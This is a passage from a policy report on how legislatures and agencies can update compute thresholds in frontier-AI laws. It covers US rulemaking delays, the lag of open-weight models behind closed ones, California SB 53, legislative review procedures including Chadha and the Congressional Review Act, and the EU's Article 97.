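When the agency issues the final rule, it must explain its reasons and answer the significant comments. The act requires only a "concise general statement", but Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, describes how courts came to expect hundreds of pages for a major rule. Courts also reject rules that the proposal did not foreshadow. If an agency proposed a threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations and then adopted 10^25, a developer planning a run of 2 × 10^25 would have had no reason to comment on the proposal, and could ask a court to send the rule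 back to the agency.

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) automatically reviews any rule with an effect on the economy of $100 million or more, which typically takes several months according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Developers can ask to meet OIRA and argue their case again, but the office answers to the president, so it is little help to them against a rule the president wants. A threshold that triggers only light reporting duties may have an effect below $100 million, in which case OIRA's review would not be automatic.

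A rule generally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication. A major rule generally has to wait 60 days from publication or from the day Congress receives it, whichever is later. Agencies have found the 60-day requirement confusing, and GAO reports that the Department of Energy has set some effective dates at 75 days to be safe. Both the 30-day and 60-day periods are shorter than many large training runs, so a developer could start a run under one threshold and finish it under another.

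Finally, a developer can sue. A court can set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its power, ignored important evidence or failed to explain its choice. A lawsuit may only delay the agency, though. A study from 2000 of 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back to agencies found that judicial review "did not significantly impede agencies in the pursuit of their policy goals", according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new research.

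None of these steps gives a developer a veto. An agency may adopt a rule that nearly every commenter opposed if it answers their arguments. An objection comes closest to a veto under a direct final rule, which agencies use for routine changes and must withdraw if anyone sends an adverse comment. Even then, the agency can start again with an ordinary proposal.

The EU's procedure for changing the 10^25 threshold gives similar warning but produces a less detailed record. Before the European Commission adopts a delegated act, it must consult experts from each member state, and it normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public feedback. It must give reasons for the act but has no general duty to answer each significant comment. A company that wants to challenge the act directly in the EU's courts has to show that it is directly concerned, which can be hard for an open-weight group that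 only builds on other people's models.

### How long the procedure takes

Scholars have argued for decades about whether federal rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that procedure has made it too slow and expensive to use. Much of the disagreement comes from studies measuring the length of a rulemaking from different starting points.

| Rules | Clock starts | Time until the final rule |
|---|---|---|
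| Interior Department rules, 1976–1990 | Published proposal | 65 percent within a year, 90 percent within about two |
| 361 major rules from across the government, 2005–2014 | First listing in the government's agenda of planned rules | Median of 401 days |
| 16 rules that GAO examined for a 2009 report | Start of the rulemaking | Average of about 4 years, from about 1 to nearly 14 |
| 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution | Start of the agency's work | About 5.5 years, 4 of them before the proposal |

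The Interior figures come from a study that covered 2,718 rules and cast doubt on the ossification theory. Pierce replied that the study had missed most of the work. Agencies expect a lawsuit, so they spend years making a proposal strong enough to survive one, as the EPA figures show. He also argued that most of the Interior rules were routine, and that ossification affects only high-stakes rules, about a hundred a year. He acknowledged that nobody had measured a large sample of those rules.

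Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports that, of 361 major rules, 46 percent took less than a year and about 11 percent took more than five years. The Cato Institute is a think tank that favours small government, and its conclusion that procedure is no great obstacle supports its case for more restraints on agencies. The sample also includes only rules that agencies finished. Still, the median was only 13 months, even though the paper measures from an earlier starting point than the Interior study does.

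Further evidence suggests that procedure alone is not the main cause of delay. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) examined all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints may speed rules up at first, though the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages. Most American thresholds are in state law, so the same scholars' survey of 1,460 agency leaders in all 50 states is also relevant. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025) found that state agencies issue numerous rules despite similar constraints, although agency leaders may judge their own speed too leniently.

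According to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), rules that began with an extra advance notice took over four years on average. The notice may have slowed them, or agencies may have used it for rules that were already complicated or contentious.

Changing the compute figure in an existing definition requires little drafting, so it might take about a year. Adding a new capability threshold would probably take much longer. Before publishing a proposal, the agency would have to choose tests and passing scores and gather enough evidence to defend them in court.

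### Open-weight models may arrive first

Many dangerous skills will probably appear first in a closed model, whose developer can restrict access. An agency that responds by tightening the threshold needs to do so before an open-weight model gains the same skill, which gives it roughly the length of the lag between closed and open models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this lag for hacking skills in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that the models had to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models released about 4 months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost 7 months earlier on the simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 5 months behind on the short tasks,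 but did worse on the main simulated network than a closed model released 7 months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI warns that these results do not cover other capabilities, so they are not evidence about biological weapons. It also does not claim that open-weight models will be just as quick to match the large jump in hacking skill that two closed models made in April 2026.

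Other estimates are similar, although they measure different things. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports Epoch AI's results for the newer GLM-5.3. On general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives 93 days for one leading model and 177 for another in December. However, the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

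Suppose an agency starts work on the day a closed model first shows a dangerous skill, and an open-weight model has the same skill 4 or 7 months later. The last column uses AISI's February 2026 estimate, reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, that the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months.

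| Time until the rule takes effect | If open models lag by 4 months | If open models lag by 7 months | Growth in the length of hacking tasks meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months late | 1 month early | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 8 months late | 5 months late | 6 times |
| 24 months | 20 months late | 17 months late | 34 times |

Even if the true lag were 14 months, twice AISI's upper figure, a rule that took 24 months to make would arrive 10 months late. The actual delay would be longer, because officials also need time to notice the skill and decide to act. Exempting training runs that have already started, as developers would reasonably want, would delay the first covered model further. With a four-month training run, a rule that took 6 months to make would first affect a model released about 10 months after the skill appeared.

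An agency could do better by starting notice and comment before models fully develop the skill, when tests of closed models first show that they are close. But the proposal would then rest on a forecast, and developers could fairly object that the danger had not yet appeared.

### Shortcuts

The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies usually do this through an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. GAO found that agencies had cited good cause for 82 of the 116 major interim final rules it reviewed, all issued without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Many were responses to the COVID-19 pandemic, and 30 carried out a single loan programme for small businesses. Courts may be less willing to accept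 the exception when an agency uses it to impose new duties.

Agencies never followed 64 of the 116 interim rules with a final rule, so the word "interim" can mislead. They asked for comments on 115, but without a final rule they had no obvious occasion to respond. An open-weight developer covered by a rule that was never finalized could comply for years without getting a reply to its objections.

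Open weights provide an unusually strong argument for good cause to skip notice. If an agency proposes to cover models above 5 × 10^25 operations, every developer in that range has a reason to publish its weights before the rule takes effect, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Courts have accepted a similar argument for price controls, since companies that hear of a coming freeze can raise their prices first. But if an agency could always use this argument, no open-weight developer would ever receive notice.

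In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of certain advanced AI chips to China through an interim rule. *Legal Considerations* notes that BIS waived the normal 30-day wait. The rule tightened thresholds from October 2022, after Nvidia had designed products for China that fell just below them. Those products appeared within weeks of the first rule, but BIS needed about a year to respond, even with the weeks saved by the waiver. Export controls also have more freedom from notice and comment than ordinary domestic rules because they concern foreign affairs and national security, so an agency could not count on the same treatment for a domestic safety threshold.

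A legislature can also set a deadline for finishing a rule. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of federal rules from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, and that statutory deadlines sped up the process further. But agencies sometimes miss these deadlines. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the Federal Aviation Administration had met legislative requirements in half or fewer of its rulemaking efforts. The FRONTIER Act gives its Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, but none concerns the coverage threshold.

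A statute could instead allow a shorter comment period or an interim rule that expires. Temporary drug controls work in the second way. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the Secretary of Commerce restrict an individual frontier model for 45 days on a preliminary finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days on a final finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. This power covers only models above the threshold, and an order could not retrieve weights that had already been published.

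### The 2024 reporting proposal

In 2024 the Commerce Department began notice and comment on an AI compute threshold, but the process ended without a final rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had told the department to collect information from developers of powerful models under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government survey and direct industry for national defence. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) dates the proposal to 9 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gave the public until 11 October to comment, 30 days after the proposal appeared in the Federal Register.

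BIS kept the order's figure of 10^26 operations for models and invited comments on the thresholds. Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) describes quarterly filings that would cover the results of safety tests, who owns and possesses a model's weights, and how the developer protects them. A developer who planned to publish its weights could answer these questions during training, but the last two would be pointless after release. The Commerce Department had asked the public about open weights earlier that year, and its telecommunications agency then recommended monitoring the risks without restricting publication for the time being.

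Some commenters wanted the government to collect more information. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Chaudhry (2024) asked in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a register of large collections of chips. An open-weight developer who hopes comments will narrow a proposal has to expect others to argue for widening it.

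The proposal was about four months old when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order's temporary threshold applied while the order was in force, so the delay left no gap in coverage during that time. A statute that lets an agency set the threshold can easily avoid a gap in the same way, by including a number that applies until the agency acts.

### Procedure as political control

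Legislators may want notice and comment even when it does little to improve a rule. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that procedure helps elected politicians control agencies. A legislature cannot watch every official, and punishing an agency afterward takes effort and often comes too late. If the agency has to announce its plans, people affected by those plans will complain to their representatives, who can hold hearings, cut budgets or threaten new legislation before the rule is final.

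McCubbins, Noll and Weingast also argued that a legislature can design procedures that continue to favour particular groups long after the vote. A statute might require the agency to estimate how each threshold change would affect people who build on published models. Open-weight developers could cite that estimate in later disputes. A duty to consult biosecurity experts would help safety advocates in the same way.

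This kind of control depends on the legislature disagreeing with the agency. If the same party runs both, complaints may reach representatives who support the rule, and the rule will probably move faster too, based on the findings of *A Race for the Regs*. Procedure therefore protects open-weight developers least when a hostile administration has the support of Congress.

Critics also object that wealthy companies dominate the comments. On the 90 EPA air pollution rules, industry sent about four fifths of the comments and public-interest groups only a few percent. Industry also had far more contact with the EPA before the agency proposed the rules, when officials make many of the important choices. In AI, large closed developers could use this advantage against open-weight rivals, of which Meta could afford to respond but a volunteer group could not.

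The objection that large companies dominate the comment process is a good reason to help small groups take part, but not to drop the procedure, because without it the same companies would still meet officials in private. An agency has to answer the substance of a comment, whatever its author's budget. One careful paper from a non-profit showing that a published model already has the capability in question could influence the agency more than a thousand form letters.

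### The four test cases

Here an agency may change the threshold, which starts at 10^26 operations, but must use notice and comment unless it has good cause to skip it.

The efficient model took 2 × 10^25 operations and matches the dangerous skill of an older model that took ten times as many. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every 8 months, they alone would take a little over two years to produce that saving, or about twice as long at the slower rate assumed earlier. A rule that takes 12 months to issue could be ready in either case. With distillation, the model might appear within months, and the rule would probably come too late. The agency could issue an interim rule instead, and it would have a strong claim to good cause if tests had already shown the skill in the older model.

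Notice and comment delays relief for an ordinary model above the threshold. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, its developer can petition the agency to raise the threshold and submit evidence that models of this size add no danger. The agency must respond but may refuse. Even if the agency proposed raising the threshold to 2 × 10^26, a developer starting a run of 1.5 × 10^26 would have to plan for the old number until the rule was final.

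Outsiders may be the first to notice the unlisted danger, especially once researchers can download the model. They can petition for a new test and use comments to tell an agency about a capability it had not considered. If the agency has authority over the measure, it still has to turn that information into a test that can survive a lawsuit. That kind of drafting took the EPA years. The good cause exception would let the agency skip the comment period but not the drafting.

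A hostile regulator that wants to lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations, to cover a model trained with 6 × 10^25, has to publish the proposed number, give reasons and answer the developer's evidence that the model is harmless. The developer then has months of warning and could publish the weights before the rule takes effect, after which the regulator could not recall them. The developer of a dangerous model could do the same.

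The administration could avoid notice and comment by declaring an emergency and issuing an interim rule. The developer could sue, but the new threshold would apply in the meantime unless a court suspended it. If interim rules expired after six months and the agency could renew them only through notice and comment, a hostile regulator would soon have to defend its threshold in public. But six months may be enough to make a small developer abandon a release.

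## Legislative review of threshold changes

Notice and comment requires an agency to explain a new threshold, but the agency still makes the decision. A legislature that wants more control can require the agency to submit changes for legislative review. This gives the agency more discretion than a number fixed in statute, but less than delegated rulemaking.

### Four forms of review

The forms of review differ most in what happens to the threshold if the legislature does nothing.

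| Form | What the agency does | If the legislature does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Sends advice | The threshold stays where it is | California SB 53 |
| Approval | Writes a new threshold and submits it for a vote | The threshold stays where it is | The REINS Act, a bill covering major federal rules |
| Waiting period | Reports a new threshold and waits | The new threshold takes effect | US supercomputer export controls |
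| Rejection | Adopts a new threshold, which the legislature may cancel | The new threshold stands | Congressional Review Act; Article 97 of the EU's AI Act |

Whether an agency can only recommend a threshold change or needs approval for one, the threshold stays the same until the legislature acts. Approval takes less legislative work because legislators vote on the agency's own text, and the statute can guarantee a vote by a certain date. A recommendation must first be turned into a bill, which committees can then rewrite. The REINS Act would require Congress to approve any major federal rule before it takes effect. The House of Representatives passed it several times between 2011 and 2023, but the Senate did not.

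Approval by statute also protects a threshold from some legal challenges that can defeat a regulation, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. If Congress enacted the threshold, a developer could no longer argue that the agency lacked the power to set it or had explained it badly.

Under a waiting period, the legislature can block a change only by passing an ordinary law before the period ends. A rejection procedure makes it easier to block a change, for example by limiting debate or letting one chamber act alone.

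### Why the default usually decides

According to *Legal Considerations*, legislation has more veto points, or places where one group can stop it, than agency rulemaking. A federal bill normally has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, the two chambers have to agree on one text, and the president has to sign it. In a typical two-year Congress, members introduce more than 10,000 bills and fewer than 500 become law.

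If a bill about the threshold had a 70 percent chance of getting through each of those six steps, it would become law about 12 percent of the time. The agency's new threshold would therefore take effect in about 12 percent of cases if the statute required approval. If the statute allowed only rejection, and a bill to reject had the same chances, the new threshold would survive in about 88 percent of cases, even with the same agency, evidence and legislators.

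Military base closures show how much the default can matter. Members of Congress protect the bases in their own districts, and after a 1977 law made closures harder, the Defense Department closed no major base for about a decade. From 1988, Congress had independent commissions draw up lists of bases to close, and each list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting it. Congress rejected none of the lists in the five rounds of closures up to 2005. The lists also survived because Congress had to accept or reject each one whole, so members could not quietly rescue a single base.

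When a legislature chooses a default for threshold changes, it makes most of the later decisions in advance. An open-weight developer worried about tighter thresholds should therefore care more about the default than about how many committees receive the agency's report.

### How SB 53 lost its rulemaking power

California chose between two of these defaults in 2025. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, which advised that policymakers should be able to update the numbers in a threshold and replace the metric altogether. Senator Wiener then turned SB 53, which had mainly covered whistleblowers and public computing, into a transparency bill, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

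The July draft covered "large developers", defined at first as anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the state's Attorney General would define the term by regulation, and the original definition would stay in force until the Attorney General adopted a new one. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the draft, the new definition could use a model's capabilities or a developer's finances instead of compute. The Attorney General would therefore have had broad power to decide who was covered, as well as sole authority to sue them for penalties.

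The draft protected smaller developers. Any definition of the term the Attorney General adopted could apply only to "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or ones well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to report this promptly to the legislature with a proposal, and it could not cover those developers until the legislature passed a new law. An open-weight research group was therefore unlikely to be covered without new legislation, at least if the Attorney General and the courts read "well-resourced" in its ordinary sense.

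In early September, amendments removed the rulemaking power and required the Department of Technology to send yearly recommendations to the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed this among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Others raised the revenue floor from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030.

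The hearing on these amendments was short. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener mentions the loss of the Attorney General's power in two sentences, and no legislator asks about it. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

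No open-weight developer testified in its own name. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which had written jointly about SB 1047, do not appear on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents either. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group did write, but the passages the committee printed do not mention the update procedure. They wanted the bill to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated people have substantially modified, which matters a lot to anyone who publishes weights.

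The silence of open-weight developers is poor evidence that the change reassured them. They may have been satisfied with a bill whose duties were so light, or they may not have had time to react, since the committee noted that the amendments had gone into print only late the week before. The main beneficiaries were probably large companies such as Meta, because the July draft already kept the Attorney General away from small developers.

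Others thought the state had given up too much. Winshell (2025) wrote in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law had been weakened after lobbying by the tech industry.

### The Department of Technology's yearly report

The enacted text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires the department to recommend each year whether and how to update three definitions. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to the well-resourced ones. The department must take five things into account:

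- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and it must follow a federal definition where that fits the purposes of the California law
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- how early a person can tell whether the law will apply to them, with earlier being better
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify who is covered

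The third and fourth factors favour compute thresholds and help open-weight developers plan. But the list does not include marginal risk, the burden on people who build on published models, or how dangerous a model is. The department could consider danger under its general duty to review evidence relevant to the law's purposes, but the stated aim of each definition is to follow the frontier.

According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies' models may one day need a new law. The July draft required the Attorney General to tell the legislature when one was needed, but the enacted law dropped that duty. The Department of Technology may still raise the matter, and the state's Office of Emergency Services will report yearly on safety incidents, but no one is required to report that the definitions now miss dangerous models.

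The California Department of Technology has no record of evaluating advanced models. Its main job is to approve and oversee the state's own information technology projects. For its first report, it relied partly on a public form with a separate field for each definition, and it promised to review only submissions that arrived before 1 June 2026. Contributors had no draft recommendation to respond to, so an open-weight developer could suggest a threshold but could not rebut the one the department had in mind, as it could have under notice and comment.

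The first report is due on 1 January 2027. California's register of required reports, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists yearly due dates up to 2039. On 7 August 2026 it had no filing date, title or link for the first report, which was not due for almost five months.

Even if the department recommends a change, the legislature will need time to act on it. A California bill that responds to the January report would normally reach the governor in the autumn of 2027 and take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the department stopped accepting input. An urgency bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In *California's SB 53: The First Frontier AI Law, Explained*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy think tank, credits the procedure with adding some "definitional adaptability", which seems fair if one expects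 the legislature to act on the reports.

On 18 November 2026 the governor's office published recommendations for larger changes from a different group of experts, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They include baseline standards for all AI developers, mandatory outside oversight and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. None of these depends on the Department of Technology's definitions. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether and how to act on them.

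In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also treat which companies the law should cover as a question California still has to settle. A yearly report gives legislators a regular occasion to reopen it. This creates only mild uncertainty for developers, since the yearly reports give early warning and change nothing by themselves.

### Federal bills that ask for recommendations

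Two federal proposals adopted much the same procedure as California.

| Law or proposal | Who recommends | How often | What the advice covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | Yearly, from 1 January 2027 | Three definitions, of the model and its developers |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 | Secretary of Commerce | At least every two years | The definition of a covered model |
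| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Director of CAISI | Yearly, beginning by 1 January 2028 | Key definitions |

A group of senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) in December 2024, and it expired with that Congress a few weeks later. The bill would have set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations and required the Secretary to base any recommended changes on whether models can pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Unlike the California law, it therefore tied recommendations to danger rather than to how advanced the models are.

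Moving the threshold would also have had much larger consequences than in California. A new office in the Commerce Department could have prohibited the deployment of a covered model, and the bill counted releasing an open-source model as deployment. The threshold would therefore have determined which open-weight releases the government could block, which is a good reason to leave changes to Congress.

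The bill's drafting leaves some doubt about whether Congress must approve a new definition. The main definition applies "except as provided in" a paragraph headed "Alternate definition", which suggests that the Secretary's recommendations could replace it. But that paragraph only tells the Secretary to submit recommendations, so the better reading is that Congress would still have to vote, though developers would want the bill to say so explicitly.

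According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have provided for yearly recommendations on the definitions and let the Secretary of Commerce write rules, including criteria for when a change to a model counts as substantial. By July the same sponsors had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which lets an official loosen the thresholds directly by raising them. Both versions leave tightening the thresholds to Congress, but only the first also relies on Congress to loosen them.

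### Supercomputers: report and wait

The closest precedent for legislative control of a computing threshold is the American export control on supercomputers. In 1996 the Clinton administration let companies sell machines rated at up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, without a licence. The limit for military buyers in those countries was 2,000 MTOPS. Sellers had to work out whether a buyer was civilian or military, and a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory soon turned out to have American machines that had been shipped without a licence.

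Congress responded by setting a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. Anyone who wanted to sell a machine above that threshold to one of these countries had to notify the government first, and needed a licence if any of several agencies objected within ten days. The president could change the threshold only after sending Congress a report justifying the new one and then waiting 180 days.

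Computers quickly outran the figure, and presidents of both parties raised it five times.

| Announced | New figure (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1997 figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 3.25 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 6.25 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 14 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 42.5 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 95 |

Congress let all five increases take effect, so the waiting period only delayed them. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they became about a quarter faster during a 180-day wait. During the first wait, Apple began selling the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the old threshold, and made a television advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. The increase announced in August 2000 could not take effect until February 2001, and by then the president had already announced the next one.

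In late 2000 Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days but did not fix the measure. A buyer could link many ordinary computers, each below the threshold, and get the performance of a machine above it, so no figure in MTOPS could describe what a foreign laboratory was able to do. The Commerce Department replaced the measure with one called adjusted peak performance only in 2006, more than eight years after the review procedure began.

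All five changes loosened the control, so the case is an imperfect guide for open-weight developers who fear that a threshold will be tightened. Congress imposed the wait because it worried that presidents would loosen the control too much, and manufacturers lost sales while they waited. If an AI agency had to wait 180 days before tightening a threshold, the public would bear the risk instead, because a developer could publish its weights in the meantime. The case is more encouraging for developers who hope for loosening, because the government repeatedly moved an outdated threshold when it hurt large companies.

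### Why Congress cannot simply veto a threshold

Congress once used a stronger form of review. Nearly 200 statutes let one or both chambers, or sometimes a committee, cancel an agency's decision by a simple vote, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The immigration statute let either chamber of Congress overrule such a decision, and in 1975 the House did so by resolution, without the Senate or the president. The Supreme Court held that the House had exercised legislative power, because its resolution changed Chadha's legal rights. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass such a measure and present it to the president, who may veto it.

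A federal AI statute cannot let the House or a committee cancel a new threshold by its own vote. The statute can lawfully provide for recommendations, waiting periods, and approval by act of Congress. Congress can also reject a threshold through a law that the president signs or that two thirds of each chamber pass over a veto.

In INS v. Chadha, the Supreme Court struck out the one-house veto but left the power it was meant to check. If an AI law let an agency tighten the threshold subject to a veto by one chamber, a court might well do the same, and open-weight developers would lose the safeguard while the agency kept its discretion. A legislature can prevent this with a clause that ends the agency's power if a court strikes down the veto.

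*Chadha* applies only to Congress, and state constitutions differ. New Jersey voters amended their constitution in 1992 to let the legislature cancel agency rules by its own vote. In Illinois, a committee of twelve legislators can stop a proposed rule if at least eight of them (three fifths) find it a serious threat to the public interest. If Illinois gave an agency power to change the 10^26 figure in its AI law, the committee could block a proposed change in the same way.

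### The Congressional Review Act

Congress replaced the legislative veto with a lawful substitute, the Congressional Review Act, in 1996. The act covers nearly all federal agency rules, so it would apply to a new AI threshold even if the AI statute did not mention review. The agency must send the rule to both chambers. Members then have a limited time, usually 60 days on which Congress is in session, to pass a resolution of disapproval through a fast procedure. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority is enough to pass it, but the president must still sign it.

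After Congress rejects a rule, the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form" unless a new law authorises it. The act does not define that phrase, so if Congress cancelled a threshold of 2 × 10^25 operations, it would be unclear whether the agency could set one of 3 × 10^25. A cautious agency would probably not try to change the threshold again. In 2001 Congress rejected a Labor Department rule on injuries from repetitive work, and the department has not issued a replacement in the 25 years since.

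Congress used the act to cancel 20 rules through the end of 2024, out of tens of thousands issued, and at least 16 more in 2025. Most of the cancellations came in the first months after the presidency changed parties, with one in 2001, 16 in 2017 and 2018, and three in 2021. Nearly all the cancelled rules came from the previous administration, because a president has little reason to approve cancelling a rule that his own officials wrote.

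This record suggests that the act is a weak protection against a hostile regulator who has the president's support. The act is more likely to cancel an honest agency's change to a threshold, whether the change raises or lowers it, if the agency finishes late in a president's term. If a rule reaches Congress near the end of a session, the review period starts again in the next session, so an agency that wants a threshold to survive a change of government should finish it by about the middle of an election year. An agency that spends a year on notice and comment would have to start by about the middle of the third year of the term.

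The act covers only rules made by agencies, and the president is not an agency. The supercomputer statute gave the president the power to change the threshold, so Congress could not have used the act's fast procedure against that decision. Congress would face the same limit under an AI statute that gave the president this power, unless the statute set up its own procedure.

### The EU legislators' power to object

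The European Union lets a single legislative body veto a threshold change, which *Chadha* forbids in the United States. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, but under Article 97 a change enters into force only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend the period by three months. If one objects, neither the other body nor the Commission can override the objection.

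The voting rules make it hard to object to a new threshold. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the Commission. The Council needs at least 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Neither body can amend the threshold. Objections are rare, but in 2016 Parliament rejected the Commission's detailed rules for the information sheets that accompany retail investments, and the Commission had to revise them.

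The European Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold. Revocation doesn't undo changes already in force, so it wouldn't help a developer covered by a new threshold. That developer would need the legislators to object within three to six months of being notified of the change, or to amend the AI Act itself.

### Different defaults for tightening and loosening

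A statute can set different defaults for loosening and tightening a threshold. Open-weight developers would presumably want tightening to require the legislature's approval and loosening to stand unless the legislature rejected it. On the rough odds used above, 88 percent of an agency's proposals to loosen would then succeed, compared with 12 percent of its proposals to tighten. Even if the agency proposed equal numbers of each, the threshold would almost certainly rise over several rounds. Safety advocates could ask for the reverse, which would make the threshold fall over time.

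Both sides can defend their preference by pointing to errors that are hard to correct. A developer cannot recover a model it decided not to train, and nobody can recall weights once they are published. The legislature's choice of default therefore depends on which of these errors it expects the agency to make more often, and the rule will outlast the officials legislators have in mind.

### The four test cases

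The threshold starts at 10^26 operations in each case, and the agency wants to change it or advises the legislature to do so.

Covering the efficient model requires a threshold below 2 × 10^25 or a test of the dangerous skill. If the agency can only recommend a change, or needs the legislature's approval to make one, the model will probably be public long before the legislature votes. California's legislature, on its ordinary timetable, would take until January 2028 to act on advice it receives in January 2027. The department might not give that advice at all, because a model that matches an older one is not at the frontier. A waiting period or a right of rejection lets the agency change the threshold without a vote, but a 12-month rulemaking followed by a 180-day wait takes 18 months, and open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about 4 to 7 months. If the agency has emergency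 powers, changes it makes under them should take effect without a waiting period, though the legislature could still review them afterwards.

Under a recommendation or approval requirement, the ordinary model, which took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and is harmless, stays covered until legislators act. They are more likely to act in this case than the general figures suggest, because companies covered by an outdated threshold tend to lobby and legislatures tend to respond. Under a waiting period or right of rejection, the agency can exempt the model by raising the threshold, and the supercomputer record suggests that Congress would allow it. The developer would still have to wait for the delay to end before relying on the new threshold.

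Recommendations can address dangers the statute does not list. An adviser needs no legal authority to propose a new measure, so the Department of Technology could recommend a test for manipulation next year without fearing a lawsuit. The 2024 federal bill would have been less useful, because its recommendations had to concern weapons and cyber risks, although it separately required a study of unforeseen risks every two years. In either case, a legislature would still have to pass a law to adopt the new measure. If the agency can change the measure itself, a waiting period delays the change by a few months. But the supercomputer case suggests that officials may keep adjusting the threshold number when they should replace the measure.

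The hostile regulator wants to lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 to cover a model trained with 6 × 10^25. If it can only recommend changes, it needs a majority in both chambers, as it would under a fixed number. If its changes take effect after a waiting period, it succeeds unless Congress passes a law in time. The Congressional Review Act makes it easier to hold votes on such a law, but the president who appointed the regulator can veto it, and the developer's allies would then need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override the veto. In the EU, 361 members of Parliament could stop the change without anyone else's consent, so the Article 97 procedure is a much better protection than its American counterpart against a regulator that has the executive's support.

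## How much evidence a regulator needs to tighten a threshold

A regulator with the president's support can usually survive legislative review, and notice and comment only requires it to explain its decision. A statute can also specify how strong the evidence must be before a threshold changes. A court can then block a change made without good evidence, regardless of Congress's view.

An evidentiary burden has three parts: who has to prove something, what they have to prove, and how convincingly.

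The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, because the side that bears it then loses. In the United States, a company has to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so the medicine stays off the market while the question is open. For most chemicals already in use, the government has to prove the danger, and factories can keep making them until it does.

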